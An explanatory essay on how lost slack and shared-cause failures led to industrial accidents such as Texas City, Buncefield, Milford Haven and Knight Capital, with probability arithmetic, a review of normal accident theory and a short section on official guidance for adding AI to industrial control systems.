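BP's control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens and did not calculate the balance between them. After a 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended that such systems show a balance where appropriate. Operators at Milford Haven had also pumped liquid into a tower for hours while its outlet was shut.

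A pressure sensor at the base would have provided another check. At a specific gravity of 0.6, 158 feet of liquid adds about 41 pounds per square inch at the bottom, compared with about 2 for 8 feet. Heating hardly affects this pressure in a straight-sided tower, because the liquid expands but weighs the same. The distillation specialist Henry Kister, whom the Board cites, advised plants not to proceed with a startup without a reliable level indication.

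The second alarm was nominally an independent check because it used its own switch, but poor maintenance linked it to the other instruments. Technicians have to close isolation valves before they can work on these instruments, and the valves leaked. The leaks delayed repairs to the transmitter, the second alarm and probably the sight glass. Because the sight glass was dirty, technicians could not see the true level, which they needed to calibrate the transmitter properly. BP replaced the valves for the transmitter and sight glass during the maintenance period but started the tower before repairing the instruments.

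An earlier safety review had concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill, partly because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. Yet BP never put these instruments on its list of critical equipment, and its maintenance system treated them as unimportant.

### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

Less than nine months later, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, describes the causes. Petrol had been flowing by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, since the evening of 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the display stayed at the same level while the tank kept filling.

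The gauge had three alarms, set at successively higher levels. All three compared their set-points with the gauge's reading, so none could sound once the gauge stuck. The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and they had no other warning. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof. About 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered after the gauge stuck and before the tank overflowed, assuming a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour, the lower of two rates that investigators reported for that night.

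Tank 912 also had a separate high-level switch, which should have sounded a final alarm and automatically closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. It failed because of its test lever. The switch worked when the lever was horizontal, and staff could test the alarm by raising the lever to simulate a full tank. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and users who installed it for that purpose tested it by lowering the lever. When the switch was used to detect high levels, lowering the lever disabled it.

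A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal after each test. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test, or fall into it.

More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it before the control room did. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which automatically started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. Nobody had considered that the depot's fire response could cause an explosion or fire. The explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the industrial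 estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday.

As at Texas City, the flow into the tank could have revealed the error, since a level should not stay constant while a tank is filling. Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm if the level and the filling data disagreed. But the depot had not upgraded, and the supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four.

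The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not always record the fault, and nobody established its cause. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the depot relied more heavily on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more heavily on the gauge because the switch was often disabled.

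One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was unreliable. If Motherwell had installed and tested a second switch of the same model in the same way, it would probably have left the padlock off that one too.

### Audits and tests that missed the faults

Independent auditors of Buncefield's management systems had checked whether the depot had a system for each task, but not whether the system was any good or whether anyone used it. The depot said in its safety report that it had critically reviewed its list of critical parts and would assess any replacement of critical equipment beforehand. But the list had no clear rationale, and nobody made that assessment when the depot replaced the switch on Tank 912 in 2004.

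An auditor who reads only the operator's documents has the same problem as an alarm that relies only on the faulty gauge. The managers approved those documents, so the documents can contain the same errors as the managers' beliefs. To find the fault at Buncefield, an auditor would have had to go to the tank, look at the lever and ask why it had no padlock.

The auditors' one relevant recommendation, made in 2004, was that the people who managed high-risk contracts should be competent to do so, and that the depot might need to hire specialists. The depot seems to have done little about it. It evaluated contractors on their personal protection on site but not on their technical ability.

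BP's auditors at Texas City came from its other sites and also concentrated on management systems. They had one week to audit the whole refinery in 2001 and again in 2004, so they could not examine every subject in every unit. They found overdue safety actions and outdated procedures, but no finding mentioned the unit that later exploded.

Physical tests are better than documents only if they test the right thing. Technicians at Texas City tested the alarm on the drum every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a rod. This showed that the alarm would sound if the float rose, but not that liquid would raise the float. After the accident, investigators found that the float had a hole in it and was full of fluid. At Buncefield, the test showed that the alarm circuit worked but could leave the switch disabled afterwards. A more useful test would raise the liquid, or closely imitate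 its rise, and end with a second person confirming that the device is back in its working position.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

The case for having several alarms depends on multiplying their failure rates. If each of two alarms fails 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, a tenth as often as one alarm alone.

Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and a fifth of each one's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a leaking valve or a contractor's misunderstanding. The shared cause disables the pair 2 per cent of the time. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 8 per cent of the time, and these separate failures coincide in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 per cent of cases. Both safeguards therefore fail together about 2.6 per cent of the time.

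In general, if each safeguard fails with probability p and a share β of its failures is common to both, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + (1 − β)²p².

The first term soon dominates as safeguards improve. If each safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time, two independent ones fail together once in 10,000 occasions, but two that share a fifth of their causes of failure do so about once in 500. An engineer who ignored shared causes would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20 with these safeguards, compared with 2.6 with the poor ones.

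Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps little. With a third safeguard that also fails 10 per cent of the time and is vulnerable to the same causes, the probability that all three fail is still about 2.05 per cent, and further copies cannot reduce it below 2 per cent. Keeping two safeguards but cutting the proportion of failures that come from shared causes from a fifth to a twentieth reduces the probability that both fail to 1.4 per cent. An organisation can do this by using sensors that work on different physical principles, buying them from different suppliers or having different people maintain them.

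The three alarms on the gauge at Buncefield are the extreme case. When the gauge stuck, β was 1, so they gave no more protection than a single alarm would have.

These formulas depend on β, which is hard to estimate in advance. A designer who examined the wiring at Texas City would have seen that the second alarm was separate from the transmitter and might have set β close to zero. The connection was visible in the maintenance records, which showed repeated problems with the alarm and repair orders that staff had closed without completing the repairs.

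### Layers of protection

Process engineers treat safeguards as layers. On a tank, the normal controls keep the liquid level steady. If they fail, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If the operator does not, an automatic shutdown closes the valves, and a wall around the tank catches whatever still escapes. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an initial fault occurs and multiply that by the probability that each layer fails to stop it.

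Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gauge sticks once a year when the tank would overflow unless something stopped it. The alarm and the operator together fail 10 per cent of the time, and an automatic switch fails 1 per cent of the time. The tank should then overflow 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. But if the alarm depends on the stuck gauge, it fails every time, and the tank overflows once in 100 years. If a lowered lever has also disabled the switch, the tank overflows once a year.

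Multiplying the failure rates is therefore valid only for layers that would still work despite the initial fault and the failure of the other layers. Someone must also be able to check each layer's failure rate by inspection and testing. The 1 per cent assumed for the switch was perhaps reasonable for its electronics, but it did not account for the lever, which nobody was checking.

BP's auditors noted in 2004 that the Texas City refinery would apply this kind of analysis in its future hazard reviews. The next review of the unit that exploded was due in 2008.

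Layers also differ in reliability. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board uses an industry ranking that puts passive measures, such as keeping less hazardous material on site, first. Active equipment such as an emergency shutdown comes next, and procedures come last because they depend on people acting correctly at the right moment, even when tired or busy. The tower at Texas City had no automatic shutdown for a high level, so even with perfect instruments, the operators would have had to notice the problem and stop the feed themselves.

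The Board reports that, for towers where an overflow could be severe, good practice is to have duplicate instruments and a safety system that operates independently of the normal controls. The COMAH Competent Authority similarly concludes from both accidents that protection against overfilling should be independent of the normal monitoring and should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm.

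### Two sensors out of three

An automatic shutdown tightens the coupling, because a false reading can stop the plant before anyone has questioned it. Each false shutdown also adds risk, because the plant must then be started up again. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, studied 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running.

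Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by installing three sensors and shutting the process down only when at least two of them detect a high level. Suppose each sensor misses a real overfill 10 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal startups. The table compares the possible arrangements. Its third column assumes, as before, that a fifth of missed overfills have a shared cause, while false alarms are independent.

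| Arrangement | Missed overfills, independent failures | Missed overfills, a fifth shared | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Two sensors, either one triggers a shutdown | 1% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Two sensors, both needed | 19% | 17% | 0.25% |
| Three sensors, any two needed | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.7% |

Two sensors, either of which can stop the process, give the best protection against an overfill but cause almost twice as many false shutdowns as a single sensor. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false shutdowns but misses more overfills than a single sensor does. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree improves on a single sensor in both respects. If a plant can restart cheaply and safely, however, its operators may prefer two sensors that can each stop the process, because that arrangement is less likely to miss an overfill.

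Majority voting among three sensors protects against one sensor failing by itself, but not against a mistake that affects all three. If BP had fitted the tower with three transmitters of the same type and set them all for the wrong fluid, all three would have read 78 per cent at 1:04 p.m., giving the operator even more reason to believe that the level was low. A mixed set could also go wrong, because two transmitters with the same calibration error would outvote one accurate pressure sensor. A large disagreement between sensors is therefore worth a separate alarm, even when the majority reading looks normal.

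### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Companies have begun to add AI to operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers official advice on this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in December 2025 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), the first of its four principles is to understand the particular risks that AI brings to such systems.

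CISA lists models of the process that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes among these risks. Both problems appeared in earlier accidents. The transmitter at Texas City relied on a model of the liquid that was wrong for the tower's current use, and the lowered lever at Buncefield unintentionally bypassed a safety switch. An out-of-date assumption may be harder to find in an AI model, though, because engineers can correct a number on a data sheet but often cannot identify the part of a trained model that contains the mistake.

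After Buncefield, regulators concluded that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. The same principle applies when an AI system does the monitoring. An independent shutdown would have its own sensor, logic and means of closing the valve, and the AI system would not have permission to change its settings. Such permissions are easy to overlook. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could alter the alarm levels on the gauging system, although this played no known part in the accident.

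An AI system could also serve as an extra check, but its value would depend on its data. One trained only on the level readings from earlier startups at Texas City might well have classed the falling reading as normal, just as the operator did. If it had also received the inflow and outflow, it could have detected the error. A line of ordinary software that subtracted outflow from inflow could have done the same, and engineers could have tested it much more easily.

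More recent official advice concentrates on attackers. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes NSA guidance that owners of national security and defence systems should assume an intruder may already be inside the network and continuously verify users, devices and communications. These checks make it harder for an intruder to forge a reading, but they can't establish that a genuine reading is correct. The transmitter at Texas City was an authorised device that sent its actual output to the control room, so it would have passed such checks all morning.

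## How a plant loses its slack, and whether this predicts accidents

At Texas City, one operator was running three units at once, and supervisors had postponed repairs to keep to the startup schedule. Ordinary decisions about output, staffing and maintenance had left the crew with less time and fewer working instruments, even though the tower itself tolerated as much error as before. Such decisions can tighten the coupling of any plant.

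The time left before a tank overflows is its empty volume divided by the rate of inflow. At the 550 cubic metres an hour that investigators reported for Buncefield, staff have two hours before a tank with 1,100 cubic metres of empty space overflows. Doubling the flow cuts this to one hour, even though the tank and its alarms are the same.

Cutting staff usually lengthens the time it takes to notice an error, because each person has more equipment to watch. In the simple model of detection, either halving the one-hour delay or doubling the 20-minute detection time lowers the share of errors caught from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. Doing both lowers it to 53 per cent. If two managers approve these changes separately, each may expect the share to fall only to 78 per cent.

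Deferred maintenance is harder to see, since a broken spare pump still appears on the plant's drawings. Equipment failure was blamed for about half of the roughly 7,600 accidental chemical releases that American refineries reported in the decade before 2011, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity (2011). The investigators linked these failures only tentatively to deferred maintenance, so the figure doesn't show how many releases earlier repairs would have prevented.

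Financial pressure can also weaken checks outside the plant. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that revisits his theory, Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors lacked the time to rate each site properly and signed up overly risky ones. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the trading profits more than covered them.

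### More alarms than an operator can read

The operators at Texas City and Buncefield had too few working alarms. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, they had too many.

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units, and lightning started a fire that stopped the unit supplying the others. Operators kept one unit of the cracking plant running, which broke heavy oil into lighter products, and shut down the rest. An outlet valve on one of the running unit's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded some five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant.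 The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, lists among the causes an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective. The control screens also lacked an overview of the process, which would have made it harder to tell which alarms mattered.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator needs 30 seconds to read and interpret an alarm, and that alarms arrive at 10 a minute. After ten minutes the operator has dealt with 20 out of 100. If one of the 100 points to the real cause and nothing distinguishes it from the others, there is a one in five chance that the operator has seen it. Reading the other 80 in order would take another 40 minutes. Each alarm may have been a sensible addition when an engineer proposed it, but in an emergency it leaves the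 operator less time for the others. Adding alarms after an accident like Buncefield could therefore make a plant's next emergency harder to handle.

HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown would have stopped the inflow without anyone having to work out which alarm was right.

### Hospitals that "go solid"

Hospitals are usually loosely coupled. If intensive care is full, staff can keep a new patient in the emergency department or the recovery room for a while. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when these spare places run out. In nuclear power slang, a steam boiler "goes solid" when it fills completely with water. The boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water, but when it goes solid, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control.

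In one large American hospital, patient A was near the end of an operation and needed a place in the recovery room. The room was full, partly because patient B was waiting there for a bed in intensive care. Patient C had that bed and was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but patient D was still in the bed C needed there. D was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him, and this wait was delaying the operating theatre. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each new surgical patient with an expected discharge, and senior managers helped decide how individual beds were used.

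Staff in a hospital this full may also start actions before they have the means to finish them. Cook and Rasmussen describe a team that anaesthetised a patient before an intensive-care bed was free, assuming that one would be, as had become routine. The patient already in that bed then got worse and had to stay there, so the team had to cancel the operation on the anaesthetised patient.

The change can be so sudden because Patient A is stuck only if the recovery room, intensive care and the ward are all full. If each is full 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are full 0.8 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the figure is 12.5 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 73 per cent. Going from 20 to 90 per cent means each unit is full four and a half times as often, but all three are full at once about ninety times as often. Real units are not independent, because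 a bad winter fills all of them, so 0.8 per cent is probably too low.

A hospital that runs full can make more money because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients, at least if it avoids expensive failures. Running full also gives staff a reason to hide any remaining slack. They may keep a patient who is ready to leave in an intensive-care bed to save the bed for someone having a planned operation, or claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned. This helps their own unit but keeps the hospital as a whole full.

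Cook and Rasmussen consider information technology itself a potent form of coupling. They cite some bar-code systems for medication, which leave staff less able to adapt to local conditions. Information systems have also helped hospitals run more efficiently, with the side effect of removing buffers that used to absorb surges in demand.

### Why slack tends to shrink

Rasmussen's model of safety offers an explanation for this drift. It represents an organisation as a point that moves within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

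People try to keep a safety margin in front of the accident boundary, but they can't be certain where that boundary is until an accident happens. An organisation that crosses its margin without harm may decide that the margin was too cautious and move it closer to the boundary. By 2005, operators at Texas City had overfilled the tower so often without harm that overfilling had become their normal way of starting it up.

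When a hospital goes solid, its operating point moves further and more abruptly, so a small disturbance can carry it past both its safety margin and the accident boundary. The model is based on cases, and in 2005 Cook and Rasmussen knew of very little research that had tried to measure an organisation's position in it.

Systems can also gain slack. Perrow notes that air traffic control became more loosely coupled once it was technically feasible to keep aircraft apart by rules and separate lanes. If organisations can gain or lose slack while their basic technology stays the same, researchers can ask whether those with less slack have more accidents.

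### Wolf's study of 70 refineries

Frederick Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) examined whether a loss of slack predicts accidents, using data on 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf measured the refineries' reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances, and used the resources available to a refinery as a stand-in for coupling. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and releases (p = .01) and concluded that budget decisions, as well as the manufacturing process, might cause tight coupling.

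*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes Wolf's measure of refinery complexity. Wolf treated a refinery as unit processes joined by links and nodes. The links are pipes, and the nodes are the points where pipes and processes meet and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of processes, links and nodes, along with knowledge of refining, to build an index that estimated the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more releases, fires and explosions.

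A p-value of .01 means that if resources and releases were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear in about one in 100 such studies. It does not measure the strength of the relationship. If Wolf used an ordinary two-sided correlation test, a p-value of exactly .01 with 70 refineries would imply a correlation of about 0.31, and resources would account for about 9 per cent of the variation in releases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.08 to 0.50, which corresponds to between less than 1 per cent and 25 per cent of the variation. An inspector could not use a relationship of this size to predict which refinery would have the next accident.

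It is also uncertain what caused what. A refinery with a small budget may have more releases because it has no spare staff, but releases also cost money and can shrink the budget. Old plants might both earn less and leak more. The complexity index has a similar problem because it counts pipes and connections. If each connection leaks once in 1,000 years, a refinery with 1,000 connections has one leak a year on average and one with 3,000 has three, even without the surprising interactions Perrow had in mind.

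*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* covers the same number of refineries over the same years. It controls for complexity and coupling and still finds a relationship between resources and releases, significant at the .01 level. This makes it less likely that the number of pipes explains the result. But if resources matter even among refineries with equal coupling, they are an imperfect stand-in for coupling, because they must also affect releases in some other way, perhaps through the quality of routine maintenance.

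Wolf's choice of outcome is another weakness. Perrow's theory is about rare accidents in which several small failures combine unexpectedly, and he says that accidents caused by a single failed component are vastly more common. US refineries have hundreds of releases a year, so Wolf's count probably consists mainly of ordinary leaks. The count could also miss some harm. Perrow reports that petrochemical plants increasingly gave their riskiest maintenance work to poorly trained contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

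A better test would follow the same refineries before and after budget cuts, compare them with refineries that had no cuts, and separate simple leaks from accidents with several interacting causes. Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that researchers had rarely tested the theory since 1984.

Sammarco, a mine-safety researcher for the US government, tested the part of the theory about complexity. He had 32 people operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting system, with half starting on each. Participants found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of the system's structure correlated with their ratings. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity prevents operators from understanding what is happening, but the participants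 never had to stop an error before it spread, so the experiment provides little evidence about coupling.

### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whom Sammarco cites, complained in 1999 that Perrow defined his concepts poorly and gave no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. For example, the tower at Texas City took more than three hours to overfill on the day of the explosion, which suggests loose coupling. But it also had some tight coupling, it seems, because it had no automatic shutdown for a high level and liquid would keep flowing in until somebody intervened. Perrow lists the traits of tight coupling without weighting them, so two careful analysts could classify the tower differently.

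One reply is to stop classifying whole plants and measure individual paths from output to action. The useful quantity is the time between the first available evidence of an error and the moment the action becomes irreversible, minus the time it takes to stop the action. This means giving up Perrow's chart of entire industries, which included dams, universities and nuclear plants, but two analysts with the same records should get similar numbers.

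*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) identifies two deeper problems with the theory. First, a system that has never had a normal accident may still have one, so a safe record can't count against the theory. Second, whether an accident was "normal" depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system, and the analyst can draw it to get either answer.

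The first problem, that "inevitable in the long run" is compatible with any record, disappears if the theory predicts a rate. Suppose the claim is that a certain type of plant has a disaster at least once every 100 years on average. If such plants run for a combined 300 years without one, the claim is probably false, because with a yearly risk of 1 per cent there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of going that long without a disaster.

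Perrow's discussion of the year 2000 shows how the second problem can arise. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a worldwide chain of failures, but the many failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought and that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. That conclusion is reasonable, and he stated it openly, but if analysts decide how tight the coupling was only after seeing whether failures spread, no result can prove the theory wrong. To test it, they have to score the coupling and set the system's boundaries beforehand.

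Silvast and Kelman would keep teaching the theory even if it is a truism, because society does not act as though it were true. This is a good reason to use the theory to warn designers, but it does not help a regulator decide which plant to inspect first.

### Organisations with few accidents

Partly in reaction to Perrow, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run dangerous technology and seldom have accidents. These high-reliability organisations included operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. If such tightly coupled systems can run safely for decades, tight coupling alone does not make accidents inevitable.

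*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the habits these researchers reported. High-reliability organisations study every known failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They employ people with varied expertise who can offer competing interpretations of an event. A small group watches the whole operation and checks whether known inputs explain its behaviour. Teams practise improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

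A good safety record is weaker evidence than it seems when disasters are rare. An aircraft carrier with a yearly disaster risk of almost 14 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of going 20 years without one. Researchers also chose these organisations for their success, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed. Perrow complains that accident investigators make the opposite mistake, blaming the conditions they find at the site without ever visiting plants where the same conditions did no harm.

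The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who proposed the rival theory and so is not neutral, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Competing interests within the military had made training ineffective and often prevented people from learning from accidents.

However, the reported habits add slack. A person who can halt operations creates time that the process would not otherwise allow, and a colleague with different expertise may provide an independent check. The physical process on an aircraft carrier may still be tightly coupled, but there is more slack between a wrong output and an action than there would be on a ship where only the captain could stop a launch. On this reading, the high-reliability studies contradict Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable but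 support the idea that slack prevents them.

Dietterich mentions that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on ships like the *Vincennes* after the loss of Flight 655, but he thinks some uses of automation leave no room for them. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the matches were wrong. He considers this tolerable if officers carefully check every match before they act. But an officer has no time to check a false match from a body camera during a confrontation with someone believed to be armed.

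### Accidents that better management would have prevented

Another objection to Perrow is that many famous accidents were ordinary failures of design or management. Leveson's view of safety as a problem of control lends some support to this objection. She agrees with Perrow that danger arises from interactions, since a valve may be unsafe only in combination with other equipment. But she holds that engineers can limit these interactions, for example by ensuring that the pressure in a reactor never rises above a set level. In her view, an accident means that a control was missing or inadequate, and that somebody could have supplied a better one.

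The Longford gas plant in Australia, which exploded in 1998, fits this description. In a hazard and operability study, staff systematically imagine everything that might go wrong in a plant and devise ways to prevent it. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) reports that Longford's managers had arranged such studies for some of the plant's risks but not all. The missing studies were a management lapse that can be explained without a theory of complexity.

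Perrow concedes that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. He reserves the term for cases such as Three Mile Island, where four failures combined, each of which operators could easily have handled on its own.

Even so, it is easier to blame bad management after an accident than to identify it before. Perrow recalls that American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. They then returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. An investigator who looks hard enough can probably find mismanagement at any plant, including those that never have an accident.

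Bad management and tight coupling can both help explain the same accident. The stuck gauge at Buncefield was an ordinary fault that better maintenance would have prevented. How far its effects spread depended on how much time and how many working safeguards remained, and managers also influenced both.

### The claim that survives

AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US government health agency, states the strong form of the theory, that in complex, tightly coupled settings a major accident becomes more likely over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". The evidence does not support the quoted part. Wolf found that refineries with more resources have fewer releases, and if that correlation is causal, spending money on slack reduces releases.

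There is much better support for the narrower claim that once an error has occurred, people with less slack are less likely to stop it, and it is likely to spread further. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic of detection times, and the blocked hospital beds are an example. The claim does not cover how often errors occur, so a tightly coupled plant with excellent equipment may have fewer accidents than a loosely coupled one with poor equipment.

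A plant's loss of slack also does not predict how many people an accident will kill. Perrow reports that after Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was, because the death toll also depends on factors such as the wind and how many people live nearby.

Managers can still track a plant's slack directly by recording how many minutes would pass between the high-level alarm and an overflow at the current flow rate, how many alarms each operator received in the worst hour of the month, and how many repairs to safety equipment are overdue. These figures can get worse for years before an accident, which gives managers a chance to act.

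## Automatic action faster than people can intervene

A tower takes hours to overfill because liquid can only flow in so fast. Trading software has no comparable physical limit. In 2012 a fault at the American broker Knight Capital produced an average of about 1,500 unwanted trades a second. At that rate, an employee who noticed the fault after ten seconds would have been too late to stop about 15,000 trades.

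### The unused code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. Some of its orders went through a router called SMARS, which split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

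The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares already traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight accidentally disabled this stop by moving the counter elsewhere in the router's software, and it did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

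In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight copied the code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work. The flag would now start the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it would start Power Peg, which had no working stop.

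The first evidence appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router processed orders for pre-market trading. From then until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

After the market opened, Power Peg handled 212 small retail orders and kept sending child orders for each. Another part of Knight's software detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

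When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

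Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router continued trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which would have been sensible if the code had been faulty. New orders reaching those servers then also started Power Peg, making the problem worse.

### What the error cost

Published figures for the loss range from $440 million to more than $460 million. The lower figure is an early estimate from a filing of 9 August, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Srivastava and Sah use this estimate in their calculation. In its October results, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported a fuller figure of $461.1 million before tax, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. This is the better figure to use, and it agrees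 with the SEC's "over $460 million".

Knight's loss was about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. It was probably so large because Knight's own orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading. A firm that drives up the price as it buys will usually lose money when it sells.

If Knight Capital had halted trading after 5 minutes, it would probably have lost less than the roughly $50 million that a constant rate of loss implies. Its smaller position would have moved prices less, and the failed repair may not yet have spread the fault to the other servers.

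Knight could reverse very little of the trading. The TRADE, a trade magazine, reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Cancelling a completed trade can leave the buyer without shares it has already sold to somebody else. Five days after the error, Knight raised $400 million by selling investors preferred shares convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each.

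### The check that would have broken the path

The best single check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC specifically criticised the absence of this control. If a customer wanted to buy 500 shares, the check would have blocked any child order that took the total above 500. It would have stopped the extra orders before they reached an exchange, whatever their cause, including those that resulted from the failed repair.

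The comparison would have had to run outside the router's own code. Power Peg's counter had once done almost the same job, but Knight disabled it by accident because it was part of the software it was supposed to limit. Another part of the system already had a record that the customers' orders were complete, which a separate check could have used.

The SEC also suggests that a double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That would have been cheaper, but it would have protected Knight only against installation errors, and a second technician working from the same incomplete list might have missed the same server. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter but would not have helped with other faults.

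The emails gave Knight 89 minutes of warning, but nobody was looking for errors, so the warning went unused. Under the simple detection model, someone who was looking and needed 20 minutes on average to find an error would have had about a 99 per cent chance of finding one in that time. The path was loosely coupled while staff could still have taken the server out of use with little disruption, and it became tightly coupled when the market opened at 9:30.

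An automatic limit on the firm's position could have stopped the trading even after that. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have passed the limit in under a second. At the same 7 per cent rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $140,000 if trading had stopped there.

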